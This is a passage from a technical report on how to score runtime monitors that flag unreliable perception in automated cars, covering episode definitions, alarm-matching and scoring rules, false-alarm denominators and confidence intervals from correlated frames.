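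With the same 6.7% miss rate and an assumed r of 0.9, the two-state chain gives an unbroken run of 14 misses in about one in 12 approaches.

Salay and colleagues also do not require the 14 misses to be consecutive, because some interrupted sequences are dangerous too. This looser definition includes some harmless sequences, such as two separate groups of nine misses, which total 18 but which the tracker compensates for. Salay and colleagues accept this and cautiously assume that every sequence with 14 misses ends in a crash.

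### What simulated drives add

Arithmetic on braking distances covers one scenario at a time, but simulation can test whether the length of a detection gap matters more generally. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, bypassed the perception of Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, and gave it a list of objects from the LGSVL driving simulator. The simulated car approached a vehicle moving at 7, 10 or 15 m/s and followed it to a red light. A two-state Markov chain determined when the vehicle disappeared from the list. The researchers varied the share of time it was present and the average time before it appeared or disappeared, up to 10 seconds, and ran each test at least 30 times.

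The share of runs without a collision rose with detection frequency until the frequency reached about 75%, after which more frequent detection made no difference. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. Even at a low detection frequency, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. The 75% figure should not become a target for other systems, since it comes from one version of Apollo following one vehicle, with invented error patterns. The finding that long gaps matter is easier to generalise, because a car that loses an object only briefly still has time to react when it detects the object again.

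That reasoning fails in a second scenario from the same study. A pedestrian walked across the road, and Apollo received a correct detection on every frame, but the link between the new detection and the earlier ones broke at random. Without the link, the software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed. As the chance of a break approached one half per frame, it no longer predicted that the pedestrian's path would cross the car's, and it did not brake. Frequent brief errors were dangerous here, although Apollo had coped with them when following a vehicle. A rule that drops every violation shorter than nine frames would suit the stopped car but would discard the errors that endanger the pedestrian. For the pedestrian, a better definition of a violation would be the lack of a usable speed estimate, which lasts as long as the links keep breaking.

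Later work replaced the invented patterns with measured ones. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted their error models to nuScenes data and used them to compare camera, lidar and combined sensors in three urban scenarios. They also review other groups' models that learn how errors develop over time. A tester could use these to generate error sequences of realistic length, although most of them rely on private data. They argue that no perception metric carries over easily to an arbitrary driving policy, because driving styles make different demands on perception. If so, testers have to work out the duration that matters again whenever the driving software changes.

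In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, a larger comparison, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, injecting errors between perception and control in about half of them. Permanent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.86 (95% confidence interval 3.08 to 4.87) and intermittent ones by 2.34 (1.83 to 3.01), so a tester should not discard intermittent errors without checking them. The study used a deliberately simple controller and covered only one junction.

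### How long a gap splits one episode into two

An alarm that is on for every other frame of 20 counts as ten episodes if any quiet frame ends an episode, but as one if the rule merges alarms separated by a single quiet frame. The table applies several gap rules to an invented recording at 10 frames a second. The alarm alternates this way for the first 20 frames. Two seconds later it comes on for five frames, goes off for four and comes on for another five. Half a minute after that, it comes on for one frame.

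| Longest quiet gap that still joins two alarms | Alarm episodes |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| 1 frame | 4 |
| 0.5 seconds | 3 |
| 3 seconds | 2 |
| 1 minute | 1 |

All five rows describe the same 21 alarm frames. A sensible gap for merging alarms is the time the fallback takes to release. If the car keeps braking for a second after the alarm stops, a driver cannot distinguish two alarms half a second apart from one. Violations need a separate gap rule, based on what resets the danger. In the stopped-car case, a single detection restarts the tracker's count of nine, so one good frame ends the violation as long as the tracker still has the stopped car in its list. Once the tracker has dropped the stopped car, the violation should continue until that car is back in the list. This may take more than one good frame, because trackers commonly require several detections before they report a new object.

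The tester also has to fix the order of merging and removing short episodes. With a minimum length of three frames, the alternating alarm disappears if the tester removes short episodes first, but counts as one episode of 19 frames if the tester merges first. Merging first is usually safer for violations, since otherwise a flickering detector would appear to have none.

Gap rules, which join alarms separated by short gaps, should be set in seconds rather than frames. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a tracker that reported a non-existent object ahead of a car for 19 seconds. The false object covered 39 frames, at about two frames a second, and would have covered 190 at 10 frames a second. A half-second rule allows the same gap at either rate, but a five-frame rule would join alarms 2.5 seconds apart at two frames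 a second and only half a second apart at 10.

Some benchmarks already merge without calling it that. The nuScenes tracking benchmark interpolates across gaps in tracks to avoid excessive fragmentation, and it scores only two frames a second, so a brief dropout can fall between scored frames. It also reports the length of each object's longest gap, averaged over objects. This measure needs no merging rule and, judging by the Apollo experiments, is closer to what matters for safety when following a vehicle.

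### One object or the whole scene

In heavy rain a detector might miss four cars at once for two seconds. That is four violations if counted per object, but one if counted per scene. Counting per scene also joins successive misses of different objects, so it can produce one long violation even when the detector never lost any single object for long.

The object is the better unit for measuring harm, because a car collides with a particular object and each object has its own distance and deadline. But objects are not equally important. In the junction simulations of Nascimento and colleagues, errors about the first crossing car multiplied the odds of a collision by 6.09, while errors about the third multiplied them by 0.24. They attribute the difference to the layout of that scene. A tester can allow for unequal importance by counting only objects in the car's path or about to enter it, and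 should publish the boundary, since Hoss warns that it may exclude someone about to run into the road.

The scene is usually the better unit for counting alarms. The monitor in the running example gives one signal for the lane ahead, and the car brakes once however many vehicles the detector has missed. A monitor that flags individual boxes could produce four alarm episodes when the car brakes only once. A tester can therefore count violations per object for the miss rate and alarms per scene for the false-alarm rate, as long as they state both units.

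Whether violations are counted by object or by scene affects how much evidence a test seems to contain. If a monitor misses a two-second rainstorm that affects four cars and catches six other violations that involve one car each, it has missed four of ten violations counted by object, or one of seven counted by scene. The four misses in the rain have a single cause, so they are not four separate pieces of evidence about the monitor.

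### How speed and distance set the deadline

A car travelling at speed v needs v²/(2a) metres to stop if it brakes at a constant deceleration a. If a stationary obstacle is D metres away when the violation starts, and the fallback takes t seconds to act after an alarm, the alarm has to come within

deadline = (D − v²/(2a)) / v − t

seconds. This assumes that the car holds its speed until the brakes act. The table uses assumed values of 6 m/s² for the braking and 0.5 seconds for the fallback.

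| Speed | Distance when the violation starts | Braking distance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 50 m | 16 m | 1.9 s (19 frames) |
| 50 km/h | 30 m | 16 m | 0.5 s (5 frames) |
| 70 km/h | 50 m | 32 m | 0.45 s (4 frames) |
| 70 km/h | 30 m | 32 m | none |

In the last row the obstacle is already inside the braking distance, so no monitor could help by braking. Such violations belong in a separate count, because treating them as misses would make every monitor look worse by the same amount.

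The deadline also depends on the fallback. If a driver has to take over after the alarm and needs 2.5 seconds to brake, the first row leaves no time. The same alarms could catch every violation in that row with automatic braking and none with a driver takeover, so a miss rate is hard to interpret unless the tester names the fallback.

The deadline in the stopped-car case depends on whether the tracker already has the stationary car in its list when the misses begin. If it does, the approaching car can still stop in time until about 1.4 seconds after the first miss. If the detector never finds the stationary car, there is no track to fall back on. Gentle braking from 40 km/h should begin 34.7 metres away and the strongest braking must begin by 21.6 metres, which leaves 1.2 seconds between the two points. Neither the 1.4 nor the 1.2 seconds includes the time the fallback needs.

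For a moving obstacle, or for a car that is already slowing, it is easier to compute the required deceleration on each frame. The 2026 paper on effort-based metrics calculates the constant deceleration needed to avoid a collision during an error, given the reaction time and the relative motion, and uses its peak to measure how serious a missed detection was. The deadline is the moment when the required deceleration exceeds what the car can deliver. In the first row of the table, the required deceleration is 2.2 m/s² when the violation starts and reaches 6 m/s² after 1.9 seconds.

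The junction simulations also suggest that a short delay can be harmless. When Nascimento and colleagues delayed the information reaching the controller by 20 simulation cycles, the odds of a collision did not change significantly, but a delay of 40 cycles tripled them.

### When the start is uncertain

A missed vehicle has a first missed frame, but fog thickens gradually and has no clear starting frame. NHTSA's information request to Tesla measures time from when an obscurity first comes into view, and two people watching the same video could easily choose moments several seconds apart.

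Uncertainty about when a violation began often does not affect whether the monitor missed it. The last moment when braking can help depends on the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle, not on when the fog began. Suppose one annotator puts the start at frame 40 and another at frame 70, the last useful moment is frame 90, and the monitor raises its alarm at frame 85. The alarm is in time under either annotation, and only the detection delay changes, from 4.5 seconds to 1.5 seconds.

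If there was no obstacle in the fog, the start of the violation can be defined by the car's stopping distance, which is 23 metres at 50 km/h with the braking and fallback values used above. The violation then begins when the detector can no longer find a vehicle 23 metres ahead, even if a person would have called it foggy much earlier. A faster car needs more distance to stop, so its violation begins sooner, and the same fog can be a violation at 70 km/h but not at 50.

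A tester can measure the detector's range in fog only when there is something to detect, and a recording may contain a vehicle only every few seconds. If the detector found one at 40 metres and, ten seconds later, missed one at 20 metres, the violation began at some point in those ten seconds. An alarm within that interval should not count as false, because the violation may already have begun. The tester can calculate the results once with the earliest possible start and once with the latest, and report both.

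## Match alarms to violations and score the result

After defining the episodes, the tester must decide which alarms match which violations and how to turn the matches into a score. Most rules for doing this come from time-series anomaly detection, which looks for unusual stretches in measurements such as server loads or spacecraft telemetry. Anomalies in that field correspond to violations in this report. The rules differ so much that the same monitor can get a poor score under one and an excellent score under another.

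### One recording, seven scores

Take three seconds of an invented recording, 30 frames long. V marks a violation frame and A an alarm frame.

```
Violations  .....VVVVV........VVVVVVVV....
Alarms      ..A......A....AA...A.AAA......
```

The violations fill frames 6–10 and 19–26. The monitor raises an alarm on frames 3, 10, 15–16, 20 and 22–24.

Recall is the detection rate, as before, and precision is the share of the monitor's reports that were correct. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. The last column shows the scores of a useless monitor whose alarm is on for all 30 frames.

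| Scoring rule | What earns credit | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if the alarm is always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-wise | Each violation frame with an alarm | 5/8 | 5/13 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Point-adjusted | Every frame of a violation that has any alarm frame | 13/16 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Event-wise | Each violation that has any alarm frame | 2/4 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Event-wise with a deadline | Each violation with an alarm within 3 frames of its onset | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
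| Event recall, point precision | Violations for recall, frames for precision | 5/8 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Range-based | The share of each violation that alarms cover | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Affiliation | Closeness of alarms to violations in time | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Four of the seven rules give the useless monitor the higher score, and affiliation scores the two almost equally. This is partly because violations fill 43% of the recording, far more than in ordinary driving. If violations were rare, the useless monitor would have very low precision under the rules that count frames, but its event-wise score would still be perfect.

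### Point-wise scores

Point-wise scoring compares the two rows frame by frame. With TP for violation frames that have an alarm, FP for alarm frames outside any violation, and FN for violation frames without an alarm:

precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Here TP is 5, FP is 3 and FN is 8. The rule rewards covering violations from end to end, which a driver does not need, and gives no credit for an alarm that comes one frame early. It also favours long violations, as in the earlier fog example. Huet, Navarro and Rossi (2022) illustrate the last two faults in *Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms*. Predictions that come close to every event score 0.50 for precision and 0.09 for recall, while predictions that find one long event and miss the rest score 1.00 and 0.91.

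### Point adjustment and its critics

In point adjustment, the tester marks every frame of a violation as flagged in the alarm row if any of them has an alarm, then applies the point-wise formulas. In the timeline, the first violation has alarms on one of its five frames and the second on four of its eight, so all 13 frames count as flagged. TP rises from 5 to 13 and F1 from 0.48 to 0.90.

The reason for adjustment is that one alert anywhere in an anomaly may be enough for someone to react in time. This is reasonable for an engineer watching a server, but adjustment can change the score greatly. In a worked example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises recall from 0.20 to 0.79 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

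Random alarms benefit most. Suppose that violations last 100 frames each and fill a tenth of the recording, and that a monitor flags 3% of frames at random. The chance that it hits a given violation at least once is 1 − 0.97^100, or 95%. After adjustment its recall is therefore 0.95, its precision 0.78 and its F1 0.86. Point-wise, the same alarms have an F1 of 0.05. Long violations are easier to hit: if they lasted 20 frames instead of 100, the adjusted F1 would be 0.53. (These are calculations on assumed values.)

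*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed by theory and experiment that random scores can match the best published detectors under point adjustment, which most studies used at the time. *No Scale Left Behind* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that the adjusted F1 of random scores exceeded 0.70 on most of the standard datasets. In a later test on synthetic data, in *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026), random scores had an adjusted F1 of 0.89. A published result that relies on point adjustment is therefore weak evidence that a monitor works, unless the same table also shows a random monitor's score.

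Several variants keep the adjustment but apply it under stricter conditions. Kim and colleagues proposed adjusting a violation only if the monitor flagged at least K% of it. With K at 30, only the second violation in the timeline qualifies, and F1 is 0.72. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) describes another variant, which counts a violation as detected only if an alarm comes within its first k frames. With k at 3, the whole first violation counts as missed, and F1 falls to 0.67. A limit on delay suits a car better than a minimum share of frames, because a monitor that flags only the first tenth of a violation may have given the driver all the warning needed.

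### Event-wise scores and the matching rule

Event-wise scoring counts each violation once. With D for the violations detected, N for all violations, and F for the alarm episodes that match none:

precision = D / (D + F), recall = D / N

The monitor detected both violations, and its alarms on frame 3 and on frames 15–16 are two false-alarm episodes. Of the seven scores, this one is closest to what a driver would notice. A long violation counts the same as a short one, and an alarm that stops and restarts during a violation is not penalized.

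With a deadline of three frames, the first violation becomes a miss, because its alarm on frame 10 comes four frames after the onset. The second violation still counts as detected, because its alarm comes after one frame. The table does not count the late alarm as false, since it responded to a real violation. Counting it as false would lower precision from 1/3 to 1/4. A tester should list late alarms separately, because they show that the monitor can detect the problem but needs to be faster.

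The always-on alarm gets a perfect score because it is a single episode that overlaps both violations. The same difficulty arises in more ordinary cases, such as when an alarm starts during one violation and stays on until the next, and it is unclear whether the monitor detected the second. The car is already braking, so the second violation is less dangerous, but the alarm gives no evidence that the monitor can detect it. Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) note in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* that one could reasonably credit only the first. A tester can count violations that begin while an alarm is already on separately, as neither detected nor missed.

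Tolerance before the onset affects the score just as much. Both false alarms in the timeline end three frames before a violation begins. If the tester accepts alarms up to three frames early, to allow for uncertain labels, both alarms count as correct, both violations are detected before the deadline, and precision and recall are 1. A tolerance of two frames leaves the score unchanged. The tester should therefore base the tolerance on measured uncertainty in the labels and also report the score without it.

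Sørbø and Ruocco recommend a hybrid score for cases in which one warning during an anomaly is sufficient. It computes recall over events and precision over frames, so a monitor that always raises an alarm is penalised for every false frame. However, brief false alarms barely lower the score. Huet and colleagues describe how a detector can exploit this by detecting one long, obvious event properly and adding very short alarms at regular intervals everywhere else. For example, suppose a monitor flags a three-minute stretch of fog throughout (1,800 frames) and raises a one-frame alarm every 19 seconds for the rest of the hour. The 180 extra alarms could each make the car brake needlessly, yet the monitor finds every violation that lasts at least 19 seconds and has a precision of at least 0.909.

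### Range-based and affiliation scores

Two families of metrics try to combine the strengths of frames and events. Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, score each violation between 0 and 1 and average the scores:

recall for one violation = α × existence + (1 − α) × cardinality × overlap

Existence is 1 if any frame of the violation has an alarm and 0 otherwise. Overlap is the share of the violation's frames with an alarm, and the tester can give more weight to frames near the start, the middle or the end. Cardinality is 1 if a single alarm episode overlaps the violation, and typically 1/x if x separate episodes do. To get precision, the tester does the same calculation for each alarm episode, without the existence term, and averages the results.

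The default settings (α = 0, all frames equal, no penalty for several alarms) give the first violation a score of 1/5 and the second 4/8, so recall, their average, is 0.35. Three of the five alarm episodes lie entirely inside a violation, so precision is 3/5. Setting α to 1, which counts only whether each violation was detected at all, raises F1 from 0.44 to 0.75. With α back at 0, giving early frames more weight and applying the 1/x penalty for several alarms lowers F1 to 0.26. The settings can be adjusted to suit almost any preference, so the score means little unless the tester states them.

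Tatbul and colleagues suggest weighting towards the middle for hard braking in automated cars, since braking too early may startle passengers and braking too late may cause a collision. A deadline is a more direct way to rule out late alarms, because weights that favour early frames still give a little credit to an alarm on the last frame of a violation, even though that alarm may come too late to prevent anything.

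Range-based precision averages over alarm episodes, so many tiny correct alarms can outweigh one very long false one. Huet and colleagues exploited this by finding one anomaly that a simple threshold could detect, then flagging every other sample inside it and everything outside it. On data from a water-treatment testbed, this method got a range-based F1 of 0.99, while the best of three real detectors got 0.46. In the timeline, alarms on frames 1–18, 20, 22, 24 and 27–30 score 0.67 even though they cover 25 of the 30 frames. Precision per alarm has the same weakness unless the merging rule joins alarms separated by a single quiet frame.

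Huet and colleagues proposed the affiliation metrics as a replacement. They assign every moment of the recording to the nearest violation, which divides the timeline into one zone for each, here frames 1–14 and 15–30. The score for each zone then depends on distances in time:

precision in a zone = average, over the alarm time in it, of the chance that a random point in the zone lies at least as far from the violation

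recall in a zone = average, over the violation's time, of the chance that a random point in the zone lies at least as far away as the nearest alarm

Alarm time inside a violation scores 1. The alarm on frame 3 lies about two and a half frames before the first violation. It scores 0.29 because 29% of random points in the zone would be at least that far away. Each of the two metrics averages its scores over the zones and has no parameters to set.

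An alarm that is always on has an affiliation recall of 1 and, if violations are rare, an affiliation precision close to 0.5. Its F1 is then about 0.67, so 0.67 is a better baseline than zero for judging affiliation F1. On the water-treatment data, the adversary's affiliation F1 was 0.69, higher than the scores of two of the three real detectors.

Lyu tested how easily random detectors could score well on 250 series, each with one anomaly. He counted a series as inflated if a random detector reached 90% of the best score among six real detectors. Affiliation F1 was inflated on 11% of the series with one random attempt, on at least a quarter with the best of three, and on 98% with the best of 41. Range-based F1 stayed at 6% even with 41 attempts, so random alarms do not exploit it, although a deliberate strategy does. The real detectors were standard methods, and stronger ones would have been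 harder to match. The result is still a reason to ask how many versions of a monitor its developers tried before reporting the best.

Affiliation is a poor fit for a monitor with a deadline because it only slightly penalizes an alarm that comes a few frames after a violation has ended, even if the car has already hit something.

### Which metrics behave as they should

Wagner and colleagues defined nine properties that a good metric should have and proved which of them each of 37 existing metrics satisfies. For example, a metric should prefer a detector that finds one more anomaly, raises fewer false alarms, does not repeat its alarm within an anomaly, or raises its alarm earlier. No metric satisfied all nine, and most satisfied three or fewer. Point-wise F1, point-adjusted F1 and the hybrid of event recall and point precision each satisfied three. Range-based F1 and event-wise F1 each satisfied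 one, and affiliation F1 satisfied none.

These tallies are not a ranking, because a single counterexample is enough for a metric to fail a property. For example, event-wise F1 fails the property about fewer false alarms because it is zero for any monitor that detects nothing, whether the monitor raises one false alarm or fifty. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting the number of false alarms next to the score.

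Some of the properties are also wrong for a safety monitor. One of them compares two detectors that raise the same number of alarms in a given anomaly. If one has no false alarms in some quiet stretch and the other has a single false frame there, a metric must prefer the first, regardless of when the alarms come within the anomaly. A monitor that warns only on the last frame of a violation would therefore have to beat one that warns only on the first frame and has one false alarm elsewhere. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that this property may not suit every application.

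They also constructed a metric, LARM, that satisfies all nine. It awards less than 1 point in total for detecting violations and deducts at least 2 for every false alarm. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0, so a monitor that catches every violation but raises one false alarm scores lower than one that does nothing. Their second metric, ALARM, lets each detected anomaly offset a chosen number of false alarms, two by default. This is more sensible, and it requires the tester to state how many false alarms a detection is worth.

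### How seizure detection counts events

Hospitals record the brain waves of people with epilepsy for days at a time, and algorithms search the recordings for seizures. The task resembles monitoring a perception system because seizures are rare, they last for many samples, and staff stop trusting an alarm that is usually wrong. Shah (2020), in *Validation of Temporal Scoring Metrics*, reports that clinicians insist on very few false alarms, for example fewer than one in 24 hours. In one competition described there, the score was the sensitivity (the medical word for recall) minus 2.5 times the false-alarm rate. The organisers chose the weights from experiments and expectation.

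Research groups used to score their algorithms in different ways, which made the results hard to compare. Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024), in *SzCORE*, proposed common rules after discussions with doctors, engineers and people with epilepsy. Any overlap between an alarm and a seizure, however short, counts as a detection, and these settings apply:

| Rule | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance before the seizure | 30 seconds | The start is hard to mark, and an early alarm may help the patient |
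| Tolerance after the seizure | 60 seconds | The end is hard to mark |
| Merging | Events less than 90 seconds apart become one | Seizures rarely follow each other so closely |
| Splitting | Events longer than 5 minutes become several | Seizures rarely last longer |

Testers then report sensitivity, precision, F1 and false alarms per day, because doctors want to know how many seizures the algorithm missed. They also report the same scores calculated second by second, which suit machine-learning researchers.

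The splitting rule also penalizes an alarm that stays on all day, which becomes 288 five-minute events, nearly all of them false alarms. In the 30-frame timeline, a maximum length of five frames would split the always-on alarm into six episodes, two of them false, and lower its event-wise F1 from 1.00 to 0.67.

The settings themselves should not be copied. Dan and colleagues call them somewhat arbitrary and say they should depend on the use, with tighter limits if an alarm triggers a prompt intervention. They would be far too generous for a car. Suppose a monitor raises 36 alarms an hour at random times, unrelated to violations. The chance that at least one of them falls within a given two-second violation is about 2%. If the tolerances add 90 seconds around the violation, the chance rises to about 60%, and the useless monitor appears to detect most violations.

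Common scoring rules let researchers compare many systems at once. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* describes a competition that applied the SzCORE rules to 28 algorithms on 4,360 hours of unpublished recordings from 65 people. The best F1 was only 32%.

### What to divide by

The false-alarm rate should be the number of false alarms divided by the time in which one could have happened, which excludes violations and any tolerance around them. If violations fill four hours of a ten-hour test and the monitor raises 12 false alarms, the rate is two per violation-free hour. Dividing by all ten hours gives 1.2, and adding more violations to the test would lower that figure further. The two rates are nearly the same in ordinary driving but can differ in staged tests, which often contain many violations.

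The miss rate is the number of missed violations divided by the total number of violations in the test. It depends on the mix of violations tested, so a tester should report it separately for kinds that differ in difficulty, such as fog and a single vehicle that the perception system missed. Multiplying the miss rate by the number of violations per hour on the road gives missed violations per hour. If a violation occurs every five hours, a 5% miss rate means one missed violation every 100 hours.

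Precision per alarm is the share of alarm episodes that match a violation. Drivers care about it, because it determines how often an alarm turns out to be justified, but it depends heavily on how common violations are. If the monitor detects a share d of violations and raises one alarm for each, with v violations and f false alarms per hour, then:

precision per alarm = d × v / (d × v + f)

With d at 0.95 and f at 0.5, the same monitor has a precision of 97% on a test track with 20 violations an hour and 16% on a road with one violation every ten hours. Its F1 also differs between the two test sets, because F1 is calculated partly from precision.

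A false-positive rate per episode has no sound denominator. By analogy with frames, it would be the number of false alarms divided by the number of occasions on which nothing was wrong, but the number of such occasions in an hour of uneventful driving depends on how the hour is divided. If each second is one occasion, two false alarms give a rate of 0.06%. If each minute is one, the rate is 3.3%, and if the whole hour is one, it is 200%. For seizure detection, Dan and colleagues leave out specificity (the share of non-events that the system correctly ignores) and accuracy because non-seizure events are ill-defined. They also leave both out of the per-second scores, because seizures are so rare that almost any algorithm would score extremely high.

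The rate does make sense when the test consists of separate trials. If a monitor raises a false alarm in two of 50 staged approaches that contain no violation, its rate is 4% per approach. That figure applies only to approaches of similar length. For continuous driving, a plot of the share of violations detected against false alarms per hour shows the same trade-off without a count of non-events.

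### A minimum set to report

Four numbers cover what a driver and a safety engineer need, with the merging rule, the deadline and the fallback stated next to them:

| Measure | Value in the timeline | Always-on alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Violations with an alarm before the deadline | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Detection delay of each violation | 4 frames and 1 frame | 0 and 0 |
| False-alarm episodes per violation-free hour | 2 in 1.7 seconds | 0 |
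| Share of violation-free time with the alarm on | 3 of 17 frames (18%) | 17 of 17 frames (100%) |

No single row is enough. The first three favour the always-on alarm, which does badly on the fourth. The fourth alone would favour a monitor that never raises an alarm, which does badly on the first. A reader with a faster car or a slower fallback can use the delays to apply a different deadline. Three seconds of recording is also too little to support an hourly rate, since the third row's two false alarms in 1.7 seconds would come to more than 4,000 an hour.

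Combining the rows into one score makes monitors easier to rank but hides a judgement about how to weigh false alarms against misses. Event-wise F1 equals 2D / (2D + F + M), where M is the number of missed violations, so it gives one needless braking the same weight as one missed pedestrian. Few safety engineers would weight them equally. If a ranking needs one number, the tester can fix the false-alarm rate at a level drivers will accept and compare the share of violations each monitor detects at that rate.

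Per-frame scores are worth keeping alongside these four. They need no merging or matching rules, so two testers with the same labels get the same result. Shah notes that scoring fixed slices of time avoids having to match several overlapping alarms to several seizures. Some per-frame scores also work before anyone has chosen an alarm threshold. Guo and colleagues, for example, mainly report VUS-PR, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds with a small tolerance in time. In Lyu's test, random detectors rarely scored close to real ones on this metric.

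The frame-by-frame record is even more useful than the scores. All seven results for the timeline come from two rows of 30 symbols. If a tester publishes these rows for a whole test, anyone can rescore it with a different merging rule, tolerance or deadline.

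## Work out how much independent evidence a recording holds

Publishing the frame-by-frame record lets anyone rescore a monitor, but it does not make the scores more certain. Neighbouring frames contain largely the same evidence, so a tester who treats 36,000 frames as 36,000 independent trials will report error rates with far too much confidence.

### What an hour of frames is worth

Suppose a recording contains an hour of violation frames (36,000 at 10 frames per second) and the monitor misses 20% of them. If the frames were independent, the standard error of the miss rate (its typical distance from the true value) would be √(0.2 × 0.8 / 36,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would run from 19.6% to 20.4%.

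Under the two-state chain, misses on neighbouring frames have a correlation of

c = (r − p) / (1 − p)

and frames k steps apart have a correlation of c^k. Adding up a frame's correlations with itself and with all the frames before and after it gives 1 + 2(c + c² + c³ + …). In a long recording, the variance of the measured rate is therefore larger than it would be for independent frames by a factor of

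(1 + c) / (1 − c)

With p at 0.2 and r at 0.95, c is 0.9375 and the factor is 31. Dividing 36,000 by 31 gives an effective number of independent frames of about 1,160, meaning that the 36,000 correlated frames carry only as much information as that many independent ones. The confidence interval widens to between 17.7% and 22.3%.

A faster camera would not add independent evidence. At 30 frames a second the hour has 108,000 frames, but r rises to 0.983 and the factor to 95, so the effective number of frames stays at about 1,140.

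The formula assumes one long stretch. With its other assumptions unchanged, a single two-second violation of 20 frames counts as about 1.5 independent frames, so 1,800 unrelated ones count as about 2,650. These also last an hour in total, but the tester learns more about the miss rate from them than from an hour in one bank of fog.

The chain formula also goes wrong when errors are a mix of brief flickers and long outages. If errors are rare and their runs are unrelated, a simpler estimate of the factor, which doesn't use the chain, is the sum of the squared run lengths divided by the number of error frames. For the invented hour with 90 one-frame runs and ten 50-frame runs, this gives 25,090 / 590, or about 43. The chain formula gives 11 for the same hour, which implies 3,400 effective frames when the recording has about 850.

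Each error rate has its own effective number of independent samples. If a monitor's false alarms last one frame and its misses last ten seconds, a recording may hold plenty of independent evidence about the false alarms but very little about the misses.

### Count episodes and put an interval on the count

Counting episodes avoids most of this arithmetic. For false alarms, the usual interval comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often unrelated events occur at a steady rate. In the earlier example, the monitor raised 12 false alarms in six violation-free hours, or two an hour. The 95% Poisson interval for a count of 12 runs from 6.2 to 21, so the true rate could plausibly be from 1.0 to 3.5 an hour. If each alarm lasted ten frames and the tester treated the 120 alarm frames as separate events, the interval would shrink to between 1.7 and 2.4 an hour.

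Missed violations are a share of a known total, so the miss rate needs a binomial interval. A monitor that misses two violations out of 40 has a miss rate of 5%, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 17%. A safety argument should use the upper end. *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* (2019) takes a similar approach to navigation satellite faults. It warns that a limited sample can show a lower fault rate than the true one, and gives conservative ways to estimate the true rate from the number of faults observed.

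Episodes can also share a cause. If nine of the 12 false alarms came from one steel bridge that the car crossed nine times, the Poisson interval is too narrow. The tester can check for this by counting the alarms in each drive. When alarms are unrelated and the drives are equally long, the variance of those counts is about equal to their mean. A much larger variance means that alarms cluster in certain drives, and the tester should resample the drives.

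### Resample whole drives

Resampling, or bootstrapping, estimates uncertainty by drawing many simulated test sets from the real one. To resample by drive, the tester lists the violations and misses in each drive, then draws as many drives as the test contained, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. The tester divides the misses in the drawn drives by their violations to get one possible miss rate, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these miss rates form the interval. The same method works for false alarms per hour or any of the scores in the previous section.

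Drawing individual frames instead breaks up every run of errors, so the interval is almost the same as it would be for independent frames. In the example with a 20% miss rate, that interval is about 5.6 times too narrow and would contain the true rate only about 28% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

Differences between drives make frame-level resampling even more misleading. In the earlier example of ten recordings, the monitor missed 1% of frames in nine daylight drives and 90% in one drive on a dark road. If each recording contains 1,000 violation frames, resampling frames gives an interval of 9.3% to 10.5% for the pooled miss rate. Resampling drives gives an interval of 1% to 28%, because some draws leave out the dark road and others include it three times.

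Even the wider interval reflects dark roads only if the test included one. If one drive in ten is dark, about a third of all ten-drive tests will contain no dark drives. Those tests will show a miss rate close to 1%, and no resampling method can recover the effect of the missing dark drives. With only a handful of drives, the interval is a rough guide, and adding drives in new conditions helps more than lengthening the existing ones.

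Drives on the same route may have the same errors, as with the steel bridge. If the monitor has to work on new roads, the tester should resample routes, keeping all the drives on each route together. For a driverless train that always runs on the same line, resampling by drive or by day is enough. When two monitors ran on the same recordings, each draw should use the same drives for both, since a drive that is difficult for one monitor is likely to be difficult for the other.

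### Keep each drive in one part of the data

Developers use recordings to train a learned monitor, set its alarm threshold and test it. Splitting the frames at random among these uses makes the test too easy. If every fifth frame goes into the test set, then at 50 km/h each test image has a training image taken 1.4 metres away. A network can score well by recognising the scene, without learning any sign of unreliable perception that applies on other roads.

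Each drive should therefore go entirely into one of the three parts, and so should each route if the monitor has to work on new roads. Every part needs some of the difficult conditions, so it makes sense to sort the drives by weather and light before dividing them.

Data used to set a threshold need as much care as test data. Suppose a developer sets the threshold so that the monitor raises an alarm on 0.1% of the frames in a violation-free hour, which is 36 frames. If those frames form two runs of 18, only two events have determined the threshold, and another hour could easily give a different one. The false-alarm rate on that same hour would be 0.1% by construction, so the developer needs new drives to check whether the threshold gives a similar rate elsewhere. If the developer changes the threshold in response to the test drives, those drives become threshold-setting data, and the final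 test needs new ones.

### How aircraft landings handle the same problem

Satellite navigation for aircraft has to relate a limit for a whole operation to a check that runs on every sample. In an LPV-200 approach, satellite signals guide an aircraft down to about 200 feet. According to the textbook chapter *Advanced RAIM*, the probability that the position error exceeds 35 metres vertically or 40 metres horizontally without an alert within 6 seconds must be at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach. An approach lasts 150 seconds, and a receiver typically computes a position every second.

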